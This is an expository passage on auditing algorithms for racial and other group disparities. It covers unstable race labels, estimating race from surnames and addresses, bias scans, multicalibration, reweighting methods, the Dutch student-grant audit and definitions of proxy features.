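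The race that interviewers recorded changed at least once for 20% of respondents. From one survey to the next, about 6% of racial classifications changed, compared with 0.27% of gender classifications. Of the people whose recorded race changed, a third had only one inconsistent entry, which could be a recording error, but 30% had five or more.

Racial classifications also changed with people's circumstances. Regardless of their earlier classification, people who lost their jobs were more likely afterwards to be classified as black, both by interviewers and by themselves, and people who married were more likely to be classified as white. Saperstein and Penner conclude that inequality affects racial classification and is also affected by it.

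Two groups of critics disagreed. One suggested that everyone has a stable race, which interviewers sometimes record wrongly. The previous year's record would then be an imperfect guide to a person's race, and unemployment would add some information because it is more common among Black Americans. In a statistical model, unemployment would therefore predict being recorded as Black, even if losing a job changed nobody's race.

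In their reply, *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) removed one-off changes from the data and got similar results. They also simulated random errors to see how often these alone would produce effects as large as those in the real data. For unemployment, the errors did so in only 2% of simulations of whether people identified as black and 4% of simulations of whether they identified as white.

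The simulations gave less support to the claim about interviewers. Random error matched unemployment's effect on being seen as white in 2% of runs, and its effect on being seen as black in 54%. The evidence that unemployment makes interviewers less likely to see a person as white is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more likely to see the person as black. The critics also pointed out that changes are concentrated among people whose race is ambiguous to others, especially Hispanic people. Saperstein and Penner accept that changes are more common in some groups but reply that ambiguity is not a fixed trait either.

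Even a few changes of this kind could mislead an audit. For example, a lender might approve 60 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. If a clerk who fills in the labels afterwards puts five refused members of A down as B and five approved members of B down as A, the records will show approval rates of 65% for A and 55% for B, although the lender treated the groups alike. An auditor can guard against this by using labels recorded before the decision.

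### Matching the measure to the process

Hanna and colleagues conclude that an analyst should choose the measure of race that fits the process under study. An officer deciding whom to stop sees a face, so a study of police stops needs observed race. A landlord on the telephone hears an accent and a surname, so a study of rental calls needs the race a listener would infer from them. A study of voting may need data on how people identify themselves. An analyst who uses the wrong measure can miss part of a disparity or misstate its size.

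This advice is good when one person discriminates against another on the spot, but it is harder to follow in a case like the lender's regional rule. Applicants from group B live mostly in the south because of many earlier decisions. Some were made by people who judged by appearance and others by officials who relied on records, so no single measure fits them all. An analyst can still state which measure the data contain and why it is adequate.

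Few researchers have done so. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, reviewed 60 papers that discussed race at the field's main conference between 2018 and 2020. In 24 of them, race was only an example or a topic of discussion, with no formal categories. Another 12 used a placeholder for "group" and left whoever ran the algorithm to define the groups.

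The remaining 24 papers named specific categories, using 14 different lists. The most common list, Black and white, appeared in 11 papers. Three papers compared white people with everyone else, two compared Black people with everyone else, eight used more than two races and two used skin tone (some papers used several lists). None used the exact categories of the US census. One paper reported results for seven categories, then five, then two, without explaining whether the Asian and Hispanic people in the first list were counted as "Other" in the second or left out.

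Only three of the 24 papers said how they handled multiracial people. One made them a separate group, one put them under "other" and one left them out. Just nine papers gave any reason for their choice of categories. The reasons were often practical, such as how a city attorney's office had stored its data or an algorithm's limit of two groups. In one paper, the researchers had no sensitive data and used the first yes-or-no feature in the dataset instead.

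That last case would make sense if the aim were only to show that some mathematics works, but it becomes a problem when readers take the result as evidence about race. In Abdu and colleagues' study, one researcher did all the coding, and the sample covered only the conference's first three years, so the figures may not describe the field today. As one remedy, Mickel has since proposed a form called CIRCSheets, on which developers record which racial categories they chose, how they assigned people to them and what they assumed (*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, 2024).

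### Labels read from faces

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, offers an example of a reasoned choice of group labels. They tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, and they sorted the photographs by skin type instead of race. Abdu and colleagues quote Buolamwini and Gebru's reasons: racial labels are unstable, skin type is "more visually precise", and camera makers calibrate default settings for lighter skin. They classified skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point system that dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer.

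The choice suited the problem because a program that receives only a photograph can respond to skin but not to how someone identifies on a census form. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When researchers tested the same companies' programs again the following year, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply.

Other researchers then used the measure without its original justification. Abdu and colleagues describe a 2020 paper that used skin colour as a "surrogate for race membership" and cited earlier work as precedent. Skin tone varies widely within races and overlaps between them, so equal accuracy for light and dark skin does not establish equal accuracy for, say, Asian and white people.

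*Gender Shades* still sorted everyone into men and women, as did the products it tested. Os Keyes argued in 2018 that researchers working on automatic gender recognition mostly treated gender as binary, unchanging and detectable from the body, which leaves no place for many transgender people. In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues found that the commercial services they tested were less accurate for transgender people, particularly trans men, and could not correctly classify anyone who was neither a man nor a woman.

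Google removed gender labels from its image-recognition service in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification from its face-analysis product. Both decisions were about selling the predictions, but the criticism also applies to auditors who use such a program to fill in a missing gender column. It applies less if they are studying how strangers perceive people and treat the output as a rough guess at those perceptions.

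### Estimating race from a name and an address

Financial regulators have made the most use of estimated labels. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that US credit card companies and car lenders had to show that they didn't discriminate by race, but the rules stopped them from asking applicants their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a formula that estimates race from a person's surname and address. Its estimates supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender.

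Take an invented customer named Marlow. Census tables show that 30% of Marlows in the country belong to group B and 70% to group A. This Marlow lives in a district that is home to 1 in 1,000 of all members of B but only 1 in 5,000 of all members of A. For each group, BISG multiplies the share of the surname by the share of the group living in the district:

B: 0.30 × 0.0010 = 0.00030

A: 0.70 × 0.0002 = 0.00014

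Dividing each result by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1. For B this gives 0.00030 / 0.00044, or about 68%. The surname alone pointed to A, but the address changed the balance. In general:

P(G = B | surname, place) = P(G = B | surname) × P(place | G = B) / [the sum of the same product over all groups]

The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent within each group. If most of the Marlows in B lived in one distant city, 68% would be too high for a Marlow anywhere else. Even if they are independent, the figure describes people with that name in that district, and this particular Marlow may belong to either group.

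The auditor then has to use these probabilities to estimate the gap in approval rates. A common method is to set a threshold, such as 50%, and count everyone above it as a full member of the group. Studies that could check the results found that this method tended to exaggerate disparities. Chen and colleagues explained why, and the example of the invented lender shows the same effect.

Suppose the lender's auditor knows only which region each applicant lives in. In the north 80% of applicants belong to A, and in the south 60% belong to B. If the auditor assigns a group whenever its probability exceeds 50%, every northerner is labeled A and every southerner B. The auditor is then comparing the regions' approval rates, 80% and 50%, and reports a gap of 30 points between the groups when the true gap is 12.5. The 100 northerners from B, most of whom got loans, are counted in A and raise its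 rate, while the 200 southerners from A are counted in B and lower its rate. If the auditor raises the threshold to 70% to be safer, nobody in the south gets a label and the groups can't be compared.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, thresholding makes a true gap of 40 points appear as 100. In another, the lender favours disadvantaged applicants over their neighbours, but a gap of 10 points still appears as 46.

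They propose using the probabilities as weights. Marlow would count as 0.68 of a person in B and 0.32 of a person in A. If D = 1 means approval and Z stands for the name and address, the estimated approval rate for group g is:

Σ P(G = g | Z) × D / Σ P(G = g | Z)

Here Σ means the sum over all applicants. For the invented lender, this gives exactly the right rates, 70% and 57.5%. It works because applicants in the same region have the same chance of a loan regardless of group.

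When a lender does treat neighbours differently, weighting hides some of it. In the extreme case, imagine a region with equal numbers from A and B where the lender approves everyone from A and nobody from B. If region is all the auditor knows, each applicant counts as half A and half B, and the estimated gap is zero. Chen and colleagues give the error in a group's estimated rate as:

−E[Cov(1(G = g), D | Z)] / P(G = g)

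The covariance measures how much group membership and approval vary together among people with the same Z, and E averages it over all values of Z. If members of A are approved more often than their neighbours from B, the estimate for A is too low and the estimate for B is too high. In data on mortgage applications, thresholding generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it. These errors could lead a regulator to fine a lender for a gap that is mostly an artefact, or to miss a lender that treats neighbours unequally because of race.

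### A disparity in a system that never recorded race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect taxpayers' race and has said it ignores race and place of residence when selecting audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nevertheless found a large racial disparity in audits. They had access to about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black with a version of BISG that also uses first names and small census areas.

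Such estimates can mislead, so the researchers calculated a range that would contain the true gap under certain assumptions. They then tested those assumptions on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records. The audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else. Because only 0.54% of all taxpayers were audited, this means Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to face an audit.

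The range depends on those assumptions. An earlier method that makes weaker assumptions could not have shown whether Black taxpayers faced more or fewer audits. The check against self-reported race is therefore an important part of the evidence, and an auditor without similar known labels would have less reason for confidence.

Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Black claimants were between 2.9 and 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. A simple difference in unreported tax could not explain this gap, because Black claimants still had higher audit rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

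The explanation seems to be that the IRS's main program for auditing these claimants aimed to find overclaimed credits, not unpaid tax of every kind. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different selection rules using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. A rule targeting overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, partly because their returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children. A rule targeting the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often than others, because the biggest sums came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. However, audits of business income cost more, so changing the rule would also change what the IRS spends.

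Self-reported race, which the estimates were meant to approximate, is a reasonable measure here. The selection was largely automated, so an official's impression of a taxpayer's race usually could not have affected it.

### Whether to collect the labels

The tax study needed elaborate methods because its data lacked group labels, and many organizations have the same problem. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe why companies avoid asking people for this information. Customers may find the question suspicious, privacy law may restrict it, and a company that discovers discrimination in its own data can face legal liability if it has no plan to fix it. Without the data, organizations tend to find problems only after someone has been harmed and complained. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities left race out of their records,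 which obscured how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities.

People's own answers are probably the most accurate source of group labels, but many people decline to give them. Paid labellers can fill in every row, but they are expensive and make more mistakes. Statistical estimates are cheap and common, but they are often the least accurate, and people may never learn that a company has guessed their race or sexuality.

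Andrus and Villeneuve worry about how demographic data might be used once it is collected. A record of someone's religion, sexuality or immigration status can help an auditor find discrimination, but it can also help an employer discriminate or a government find people to deport. Communities may also lose control over how others define them. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes argue that systems that ignore race will reproduce existing inequality, while systems that use it must rely on categories that are unequal by definition.

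A different objection is that the state should not classify citizens by race at all, however good its reasons. In 2003 Californians voted by a wide margin against Proposition 54, which would have stopped state and local government from classifying people by race in most of their work. France has gone further toward this position. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race. Supporters of collecting data answer that counting people to check for discrimination differs from using race to decide what they get. That answer won't satisfy someone who thinks official categories themselves keep racial division alive.

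The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally restricts the use of data on race, religion and sexuality. As an exception, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones.

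In the United States, an executive order in April 2025 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, and the changes at the lending, trade and employment agencies followed. Companies now have less reason to measure such disparities for federal regulators, but states, cities and private plaintiffs can still give them a reason to measure them.

Some researchers use demographics reported by a sample of volunteers, rather than asking everyone or relying only on guesses. *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) used information from Uber customers who had reported their own demographics and agreed to its use in research. A company can use such a sample to test how wrong its estimates are without putting a race column in its main database. However, volunteers may differ from the people who decline.

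## Can bias be found without naming the groups first?

An organization that has no data on race, and little faith in estimates based on surnames and addresses, can still look for people its model works badly for and then ask who they are. Auditors usually name the groups first and then compare them. Reversing that order also appeals to critics of fixed racial categories, because the auditor doesn't have to build those categories into the test.

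The search needs some limit on what counts as a group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that any imperfect model could be called unfair to the people it misclassified, but that group is only a list of the model's mistakes. Researchers therefore look for groups defined by recorded features, such as self-employed people in the south.

Leaving race out of a model is a different and much weaker step, because it restricts the model's inputs without checking its outputs. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for handling missing demographic data, calls this "fairness under unawareness".

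### Searching for the worst predictions

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) introduces a "bias scan", which compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes and looks for the subgroup where they differ most. A subgroup can be any combination of values from the recorded columns. Four columns with five values each allow about 924,000 subgroups, and a fifth such column raises the number to nearly 29 million, so the program needs a way to search without checking every subgroup.

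Suppose the invented lender runs a trial in which it lends to all 1,000 applicants. Its model predicts that 80% of northerners and 50% of southerners will repay, which turns out to be right for each region as a whole. The lender has no group labels, but it knows who is self-employed:

| | Applicants | Predicted to repay | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, salaried | 300 | 80% | 80% |
| North, self-employed | 200 | 80% | 80% |
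| South, salaried | 300 | 50% | 40% |
| South, self-employed | 200 | 50% | 65% |

To find people whom the model underrates, the scan gives each subgroup a score:

score = max over q ≥ 1 of [log(q) × Σ y_i − Σ log(1 − p_i + q × p_i)]

Here y_i is 1 if applicant i repaid and 0 otherwise, p_i is the predicted probability, and Σ sums over the applicants in the subgroup. The scan multiplies the predicted odds by q, using the value of q that fits the subgroup best. Large subgroups with bad predictions get high scores.

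The scan starts with all applicants. The model predicted 650 repayments and 650 applicants repaid, so the score is 0. Next, the scan tries each choice of employment across both regions. Self-employed applicants repaid 290 loans against a predicted 260, for a score of 5.7, while salaried applicants score 0. The scan keeps the self-employed and tries each choice of region. Northerners score 0, but southerners repaid 130 loans against a predicted 100, which raises the score to 9.1. The scan then checks employment again, finds no higher score, and stops at self-employed southerners. Searching one column at a time is fast, but it can miss the highest-scoring subgroup.

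Some subgroup will always look worst, even when a model is right. Zhang and Neill therefore simulate many sets of outcomes in which the predictions are correct, scan each set, and count how often its top score is at least as high as the top score from the real data. In the lender's case, that would happen in fewer than one simulation in a thousand.

The researchers tested the scan on 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, in which ProPublica had reported racial disparities. The predictions showed no significant bias by race, but they were too low for people with more than five prior offences (60% predicted to reoffend, 72% did) and too high for people with none (38% predicted, 29% did). After the researchers adjusted for prior offences, the scan identified two more groups. The model underestimated the risk for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% actual) and overestimated it for women charged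 with misdemeanors whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 (38% predicted, 21% actual). The second group has only 202 members and is defined by an odd list of scores, so that finding deserves less trust than the one about young men.

These results don't refute ProPublica's findings. ProPublica compared error rates, which can differ by race even when predicted risks match observed outcomes. Zhang and Neill didn't have to decide in advance to examine race, but they could rule it out only because the data they scanned included columns for race and sex.

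Researchers can run a similar search on a dataset before anyone trains a model to make decisions. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses many columns into a few that capture most of the variation, but it reproduces some people's records less accurately than others'. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) describes a method that, without being given any labels, divides people into two groups so that this difference in accuracy is as large as possible. The method then applies an existing technique to even out the accuracy between the groups.

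### Accuracy for every subgroup at once

Correcting the worst subgroup may leave others wrong. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) propose a stronger standard, multicalibration, which requires accurate predictions across a very large collection of overlapping subgroups. In their example, a lender's model gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low score. That score may be right on average, and so calibrated for the community, while creditworthy members are denied loans.

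Let C be the collection of subgroups, x_i the prediction for person i, and p*_i the true probability of the outcome given all the information available to the model. The tolerance α is a small number such as 0.05. A model is α-calibrated on a subgroup S if some part S′, containing at least a share 1 − α of S, meets this condition for every predicted value v:

|average of (x_i − p*_i) over people in S′ with x_i = v| ≤ α

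A model is α-multicalibrated on a collection of subgroups C if it is α-calibrated on every subgroup in C. If α is 0.05, for example, people in a subgroup who receive a prediction of 65% must have an average true probability between 60% and 70%. Up to 5% of the subgroup can be excluded from this requirement.

The lender's model is calibrated for the north and for the south, but it fails for the self-employed in the south. A simple correction procedure would raise the prediction for this group from 50% to 65%. The average prediction for all southerners would then be 56%, which is too high because the model still overrates salaried southerners. Lowering the prediction for salaried southerners to 40% would fix that, and the predictions would then be correct for every subgroup defined by region and employment. Real procedures repeat such corrections until the error for every subgroup is within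 the tolerance.

This protects people only as far as the recorded features can identify them. Suppose 80 of the self-employed southerners belong to group A and repay at 80%, while the other 120 belong to group B and repay at 55%. The average is still 65%, so the corrected model underrates A and overrates B, and the lender couldn't detect either error from its data.

The amount of data multicalibration needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so going from a thousand subgroups to a million roughly doubles it. Multicalibration also barely reduces overall accuracy. Computing time is a bigger obstacle because it generally rises in proportion to the number of subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a method that was faster in every case would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists consider very hard.

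Multicalibration is still used in practice. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that ordinary training sometimes produces nearly multicalibrated predictions, although a later correction usually improves them. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a version for very large online systems that doesn't require engineers to specify protected groups, which they often find difficult.

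Kearns and colleagues pursue the same goal for decisions instead of predictions. They imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a program that approves only the Black men and the white women. An auditor who checks race and gender separately finds a 50% approval rate for each race and each gender, even though the program rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

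Their method searches combinations of protected attributes for such gaps. Checking every combination is impractical because the number doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. They prove that no fast method is likely to work in every case, but on a dataset about crime in US communities, standard learning programs handled subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes. Nobody had to name "Black women" as a group beforehand, but the method still needed data labelled by race and gender.

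### Protecting whoever is worst off

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error. A small group contributes little to that average, so the model can perform badly for the group and still have a low average error. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) add in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that badly served users may leave, which makes the group even smaller in the next round of training. In one of their simulations, two groups started out equal in size, and the model was equally accurate for both. After several hundred rounds of ordinary training, one group had nearly disappeared.

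Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), trains the model for the worst plausible mix of users:

worst-case loss = max over Q within distance r of P of (average loss under Q)

P is the actual mix of users, and Q is another mix that gives some of them more weight. The developer must supply one demographic fact, a lower bound on the size of the smallest group, which sets the distance r. If that group's share of users is at least a, then r = (1/a − 1)², which is 16 when a is a fifth and 81 when a is a tenth. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the average loss of any group that large, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on each group's average loss. In practice, training ignores people whose loss is below a cutoff and gives extra weight to those far above it.

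Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on a program that suggests the next word as people type. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets with its help. In simulations based on the workers' answers, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and raised the share of its users who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction for the majority dialect fell slightly.

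Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) suits text tools better than bank lending. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the "minority" it protects may not match any group known to have suffered discrimination. That minority may instead consist of people with unusual or wrongly recorded data.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid protecting random outliers. They train two models against each other. A learner makes the predictions, while an adversary looks at people's features and outcomes and puts more weight wherever it expects the learner to make mistakes:

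min over learner, max over adversary, of Σ λ(x_i, y_i) × loss_i

Here λ is the weight for a person with features x_i and outcome y_i. The adversary in the experiments was a simple linear model, so it could single out broad, describable regions of the data but not scattered errors.

They hid race and sex during training and used them only to check the results. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. For the group with the lowest AUC in each dataset, the figures were:

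| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school (LSAC) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains are small, and on COMPAS the worst-off group did slightly worse than under ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this is because the outcome records in COMPAS are unreliable and the other columns reveal less about race. A simple model could guess race correctly for 90% of people in the income data and 94% in the law school data, but for only 61% in COMPAS. Accuracy can look high in a mostly white dataset, though, because always guessing "white" would also score well. Still, the adversary can't direct help to a group if nothing in the data correlates with membership in it.

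More recent methods depend on the same condition. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a program that learns its own groups. A theorem in the paper limits how far this program can fall short of one given the real groups, but the limit depends on how closely the learned groups resemble the real ones, which a developer without group labels can't check. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) describes a method that finds ordinary attributes on which a model performs unevenly and trains the model to close those gaps. This helps with race or sex to the extent that the chosen attributes correlate with them.

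### The Dutch student grants

The most informative real-world test comes from the Netherlands, where researchers could compare the groups a program found with official figures on migration background. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a scoring rule to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) re-audited the rule with a program that had no data on students' origins, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

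The rule relied mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. An 18-year-old in the lowest level of vocational education who lived within a kilometre of her parents scored 120 points, while a 19-year-old university student living more than 50 kilometres away scored 16. DUO treated anyone who scored 60 or more as high risk.

The auditing program starts with all students in one cluster and splits it repeatedly. The chosen measure here is whether DUO's rule rated a student as high risk. At each step, the program takes the cluster in which this measure varies most and divides it into two sets of students with similar features. It keeps the split if both sets are large enough and at least one has an average at least as high as that of the cluster that was split. The researchers built the clusters from 80% of the data and tested the differences between them on the other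 20%.

For 2014 they had 214,599 students with a usable score, and the program found three clusters. Nobody had data on the origins of individual students, but Statistics Netherlands supplied the percentage with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. From these the researchers estimated the make-up of each cluster:

| Cluster | Share of students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
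|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data gave similar results with two clusters. The rule rated 46% of the first cluster and 17% of the second as high risk. An estimated 36% of people in the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 14% in the second.

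The clusters helped identify the students whom the rule had disadvantaged, but this was a fairly easy test. The program grouped students by the same three features that DUO's rule used to score them, so it was bound to find something like "vocational students who live near home". Anyone could have identified that group by reading the scoring table. A rule with hundreds of inputs, or an undisclosed one, would be a harder and more useful test.

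The high-risk cluster also differs from the disadvantaged group. The researchers estimate that about 41% of its members had a non-European background, and that roughly two-thirds of all students with such a background were in the other clusters. The researchers needed the official statistics to show that a finding about vocational students was also about migrants. An earlier audit had used those statistics to establish the disparity. In 2024 the Dutch government apologized for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and announced €61 million in compensation.

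### Building categories from the data

Some critics of racial labels want to replace them with categories learned from the data, as Benthall and Haynes propose in *Racial categories in machine learning*. They argue that segregation sustains racial categories. Institutions sort people by perceived race into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs, the resulting inequalities make the categories look real, and the sorting continues. A program could look for segregation in the data and make sure that people on either side of a divide get similar treatment.

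In one sketch of such a method, the program starts with facts about each person that affect how others classify them by race, such as appearance, class and national origin. It adds these up for each district and uses principal component analysis to find the combination of features that differs most between districts. It then scores each resident on that combination and uses a cutoff to divide residents into race-like groups, which can be used in an ordinary fairness test. A second version replaces districts with pairs of socially connected people.

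The categories would differ between cities and change as each city changed, which answers the complaint that a national list of races treats a local arrangement as permanent. But the program still gives each person one value, and it starts with skin colour and ancestry because the researchers already know these matter to race. Without that guidance, the strongest division it found in a university town might be between students and pensioners.

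Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system. They suggest checking whether its groups match people's recorded race, and say a mismatch might mean that the method had failed or that it had found an unrecognized form of discrimination. An auditor would need other evidence to tell which. Hanna and colleagues welcome the attention to a particular kind of inequality but say it would be "a grave error" to replace existing racial categories with inferred ones. They also object that the proposal covers only segregation by place, though the version for social connections extends somewhat further.

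Clara Belitz and colleagues, in *Constructing categories* (2023), suggest instead asking people which identities matter to them. Their main example is educational software, which may work less well for some students than for others. They propose surveying and interviewing the students in a given setting, building categories from the answers, and then running the usual fairness tests on those categories. Students would still have group labels, but they would help choose them. This method could reveal divisions that no official list includes. It also takes time, and categories made for one school may not allow a comparison with another.

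### Deciding whether a cluster matters

A program that searches through thousands of possible groups will find some that differ by chance. Holstege and colleagues simulated data with no bias and found that their clusters still appeared to differ when tested on the same data used to form them. The differences disappeared on new data. Testing several clusters also produced too many false alarms until they applied a stricter standard, which made real differences harder to detect.

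Kearns and colleagues similarly criticize the bias scan, which considers every possible subgroup and so risks fitting noise. Zhang and Neill's simulations address much of this problem. When Zhang and Neill held back half of each of several datasets, the subgroups they had found in the first half were still biased in the same direction in the second, but by less. An auditor should therefore trust such a scan more to locate a bias than to measure its size.

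A difference found in a large sample can still be unimportant. In the Dutch data, the program rated the middle cluster as significantly different from everyone else, although the gap was only two percentage points.

Bias in the recorded outcome is harder to deal with. The health-care algorithm that used cost to stand for need could have been multicalibrated for cost and still have given Black patients too little help. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address unfair data. In Lahoti and colleagues' method, the adversary treats a correct prediction as an error when it disagrees with a wrong record. The Dutch researchers compared risk ratings instead of outcomes, because DUO had checked only 3,179 students by hand. Their clusters therefore show whom the rule targeted, but not whether it was wrong about them more often.

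Finally, someone has to explain why a difference between clusters is unjust. The philosopher Youjin Kong makes this point about audits of intersecting subgroups in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). Intersectionality, as Black feminist scholars developed it, concerns how systems such as racism and sexism combine. Kong objects that fairness researchers have reduced it to combining attributes and equalizing the numbers across the resulting groups, which leaves out the oppression that made those combinations worth examining. She adds that an auditor must either keep dividing people into smaller groups forever or stop at an arbitrary point.

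Computer scientists decide when to stop dividing people into smaller groups for reasons such as sample size and computing time. Those reasons have nothing to do with who is oppressed, so they don't answer Kong's objection. But her objection is stronger against treating equal numbers as proof of fairness than against using unequal ones as a reason to investigate. In Kearns and colleagues' example, an auditor needs the count to discover that the program rejects every Black woman, even though the count doesn't explain why.

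In law, a group usually matters because it is on a list of protected categories. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. A clustering program might well have identified part-time workers as the affected group, but the court found indirect sex discrimination because more than 80% of them were women. The scanning method in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) also relies on a protected category. The user first marks who belongs to a protected class, and the program then searches for the subgroups in which members of that class fare worst.

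## When is a feature a proxy, and how does a proxy differ from a cause?

In the Spanish pension case, part-time work was a proxy for sex in the loose sense that it carried information about a protected category. Almost every column in a dataset does this to some degree, so researchers have proposed stricter definitions, but they disagree about what else to require.

A feature can be related to a group, a decision or an outcome, and any one of these relationships can exist without the others. For the invented lender, living in the south is evidence of belonging to group B, since 60% of southern applicants belong to B, compared with 20% of northern ones. Living in the south also causes refusals, because the lender approves a smaller share of southerners. We can't tell from approval records whether it also causes people to miss payments. A feature can be a proxy for a group whether or not it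 causes the outcome.

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared earlier definitions and found that they draw on the same few elements. The most basic is capacity, which is how well the feature predicts the category. Another is use, meaning that the feature influences the decision. Some researchers also require that decisions differ between groups, or that the model uses the feature because of its connection to the category. Tschantz concludes that no combination of these elements is the one correct definition.

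### Features that predict the category

Capacity is the easiest element to measure, but using it alone would count too many features as proxies. A genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant predicts sickle-cell anaemia. The variant is also more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result predicts race to some extent. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, because a doctor uses it for its direct connection with the disease.

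The measurement also depends on which population the auditor decides is relevant. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the category worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Capacity is also too narrow a criterion, because an employer who wrongly believes that a hobby is typical of one race can use it to discriminate even though it doesn't predict race.

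Several features that look harmless separately can predict a category together. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call a single revealing feature a simple proxy and a revealing combination a complex proxy. In their example, a boys' school starts to admit girls. Having attended the school soon reveals little about a person's sex, and neither does being over a certain age, but all former pupils over that age are male. An auditor who checks one column at a time would miss this combination.

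A column can reveal little about sex on average even when some of its values reveal it almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues measured how much each column in Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, reveals about sex on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The column for a person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.27. Yet of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one were men, and of the 2,331 listed as wives, all but three were women. The score is low because other entries, such as "unmarried" and "own child", are much less informative.

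### A test built for lenders

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test to find revealing values of this kind. Nirek Sharma works for Upstart Network, an American online lender, and presents the paper's views as personal. The auditor divides a feature into slices, such as individual job titles or income ranges, and calculates the share of people in each slice who belong to a given group. The feature counts as a proxy if the share in any slice reaches a threshold T.

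A single threshold for every group would be lopsided. Suppose the auditor flagged a slice whenever 95% of its members belonged to the group. For a group that makes up half the population, the slice would have to be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. This ratio is the Bayes factor, written b below. For a group that makes up 3% of the population the same rule requires a factor of about 614, so it would hardly ever catch a feature that exposes a small minority. Sharma therefore fixes b and lets the threshold vary with π, the group's share of the population:

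T = bπ / (1 − π + bπ)

With b = 19, T is 95% for a group of 50% and 37% for a group of 3%.

Three-quarters of the lender's applicants from B live in the south, compared with a third of those from A, so living in the south has a Bayes factor of 2.25. Because B makes up 40% of all applicants, the threshold for treating region as a proxy is that 93% of southern applicants belong to B. Only 60% do, so the test does not flag region, even though the lender's entire 12.5-point gap arises through region.

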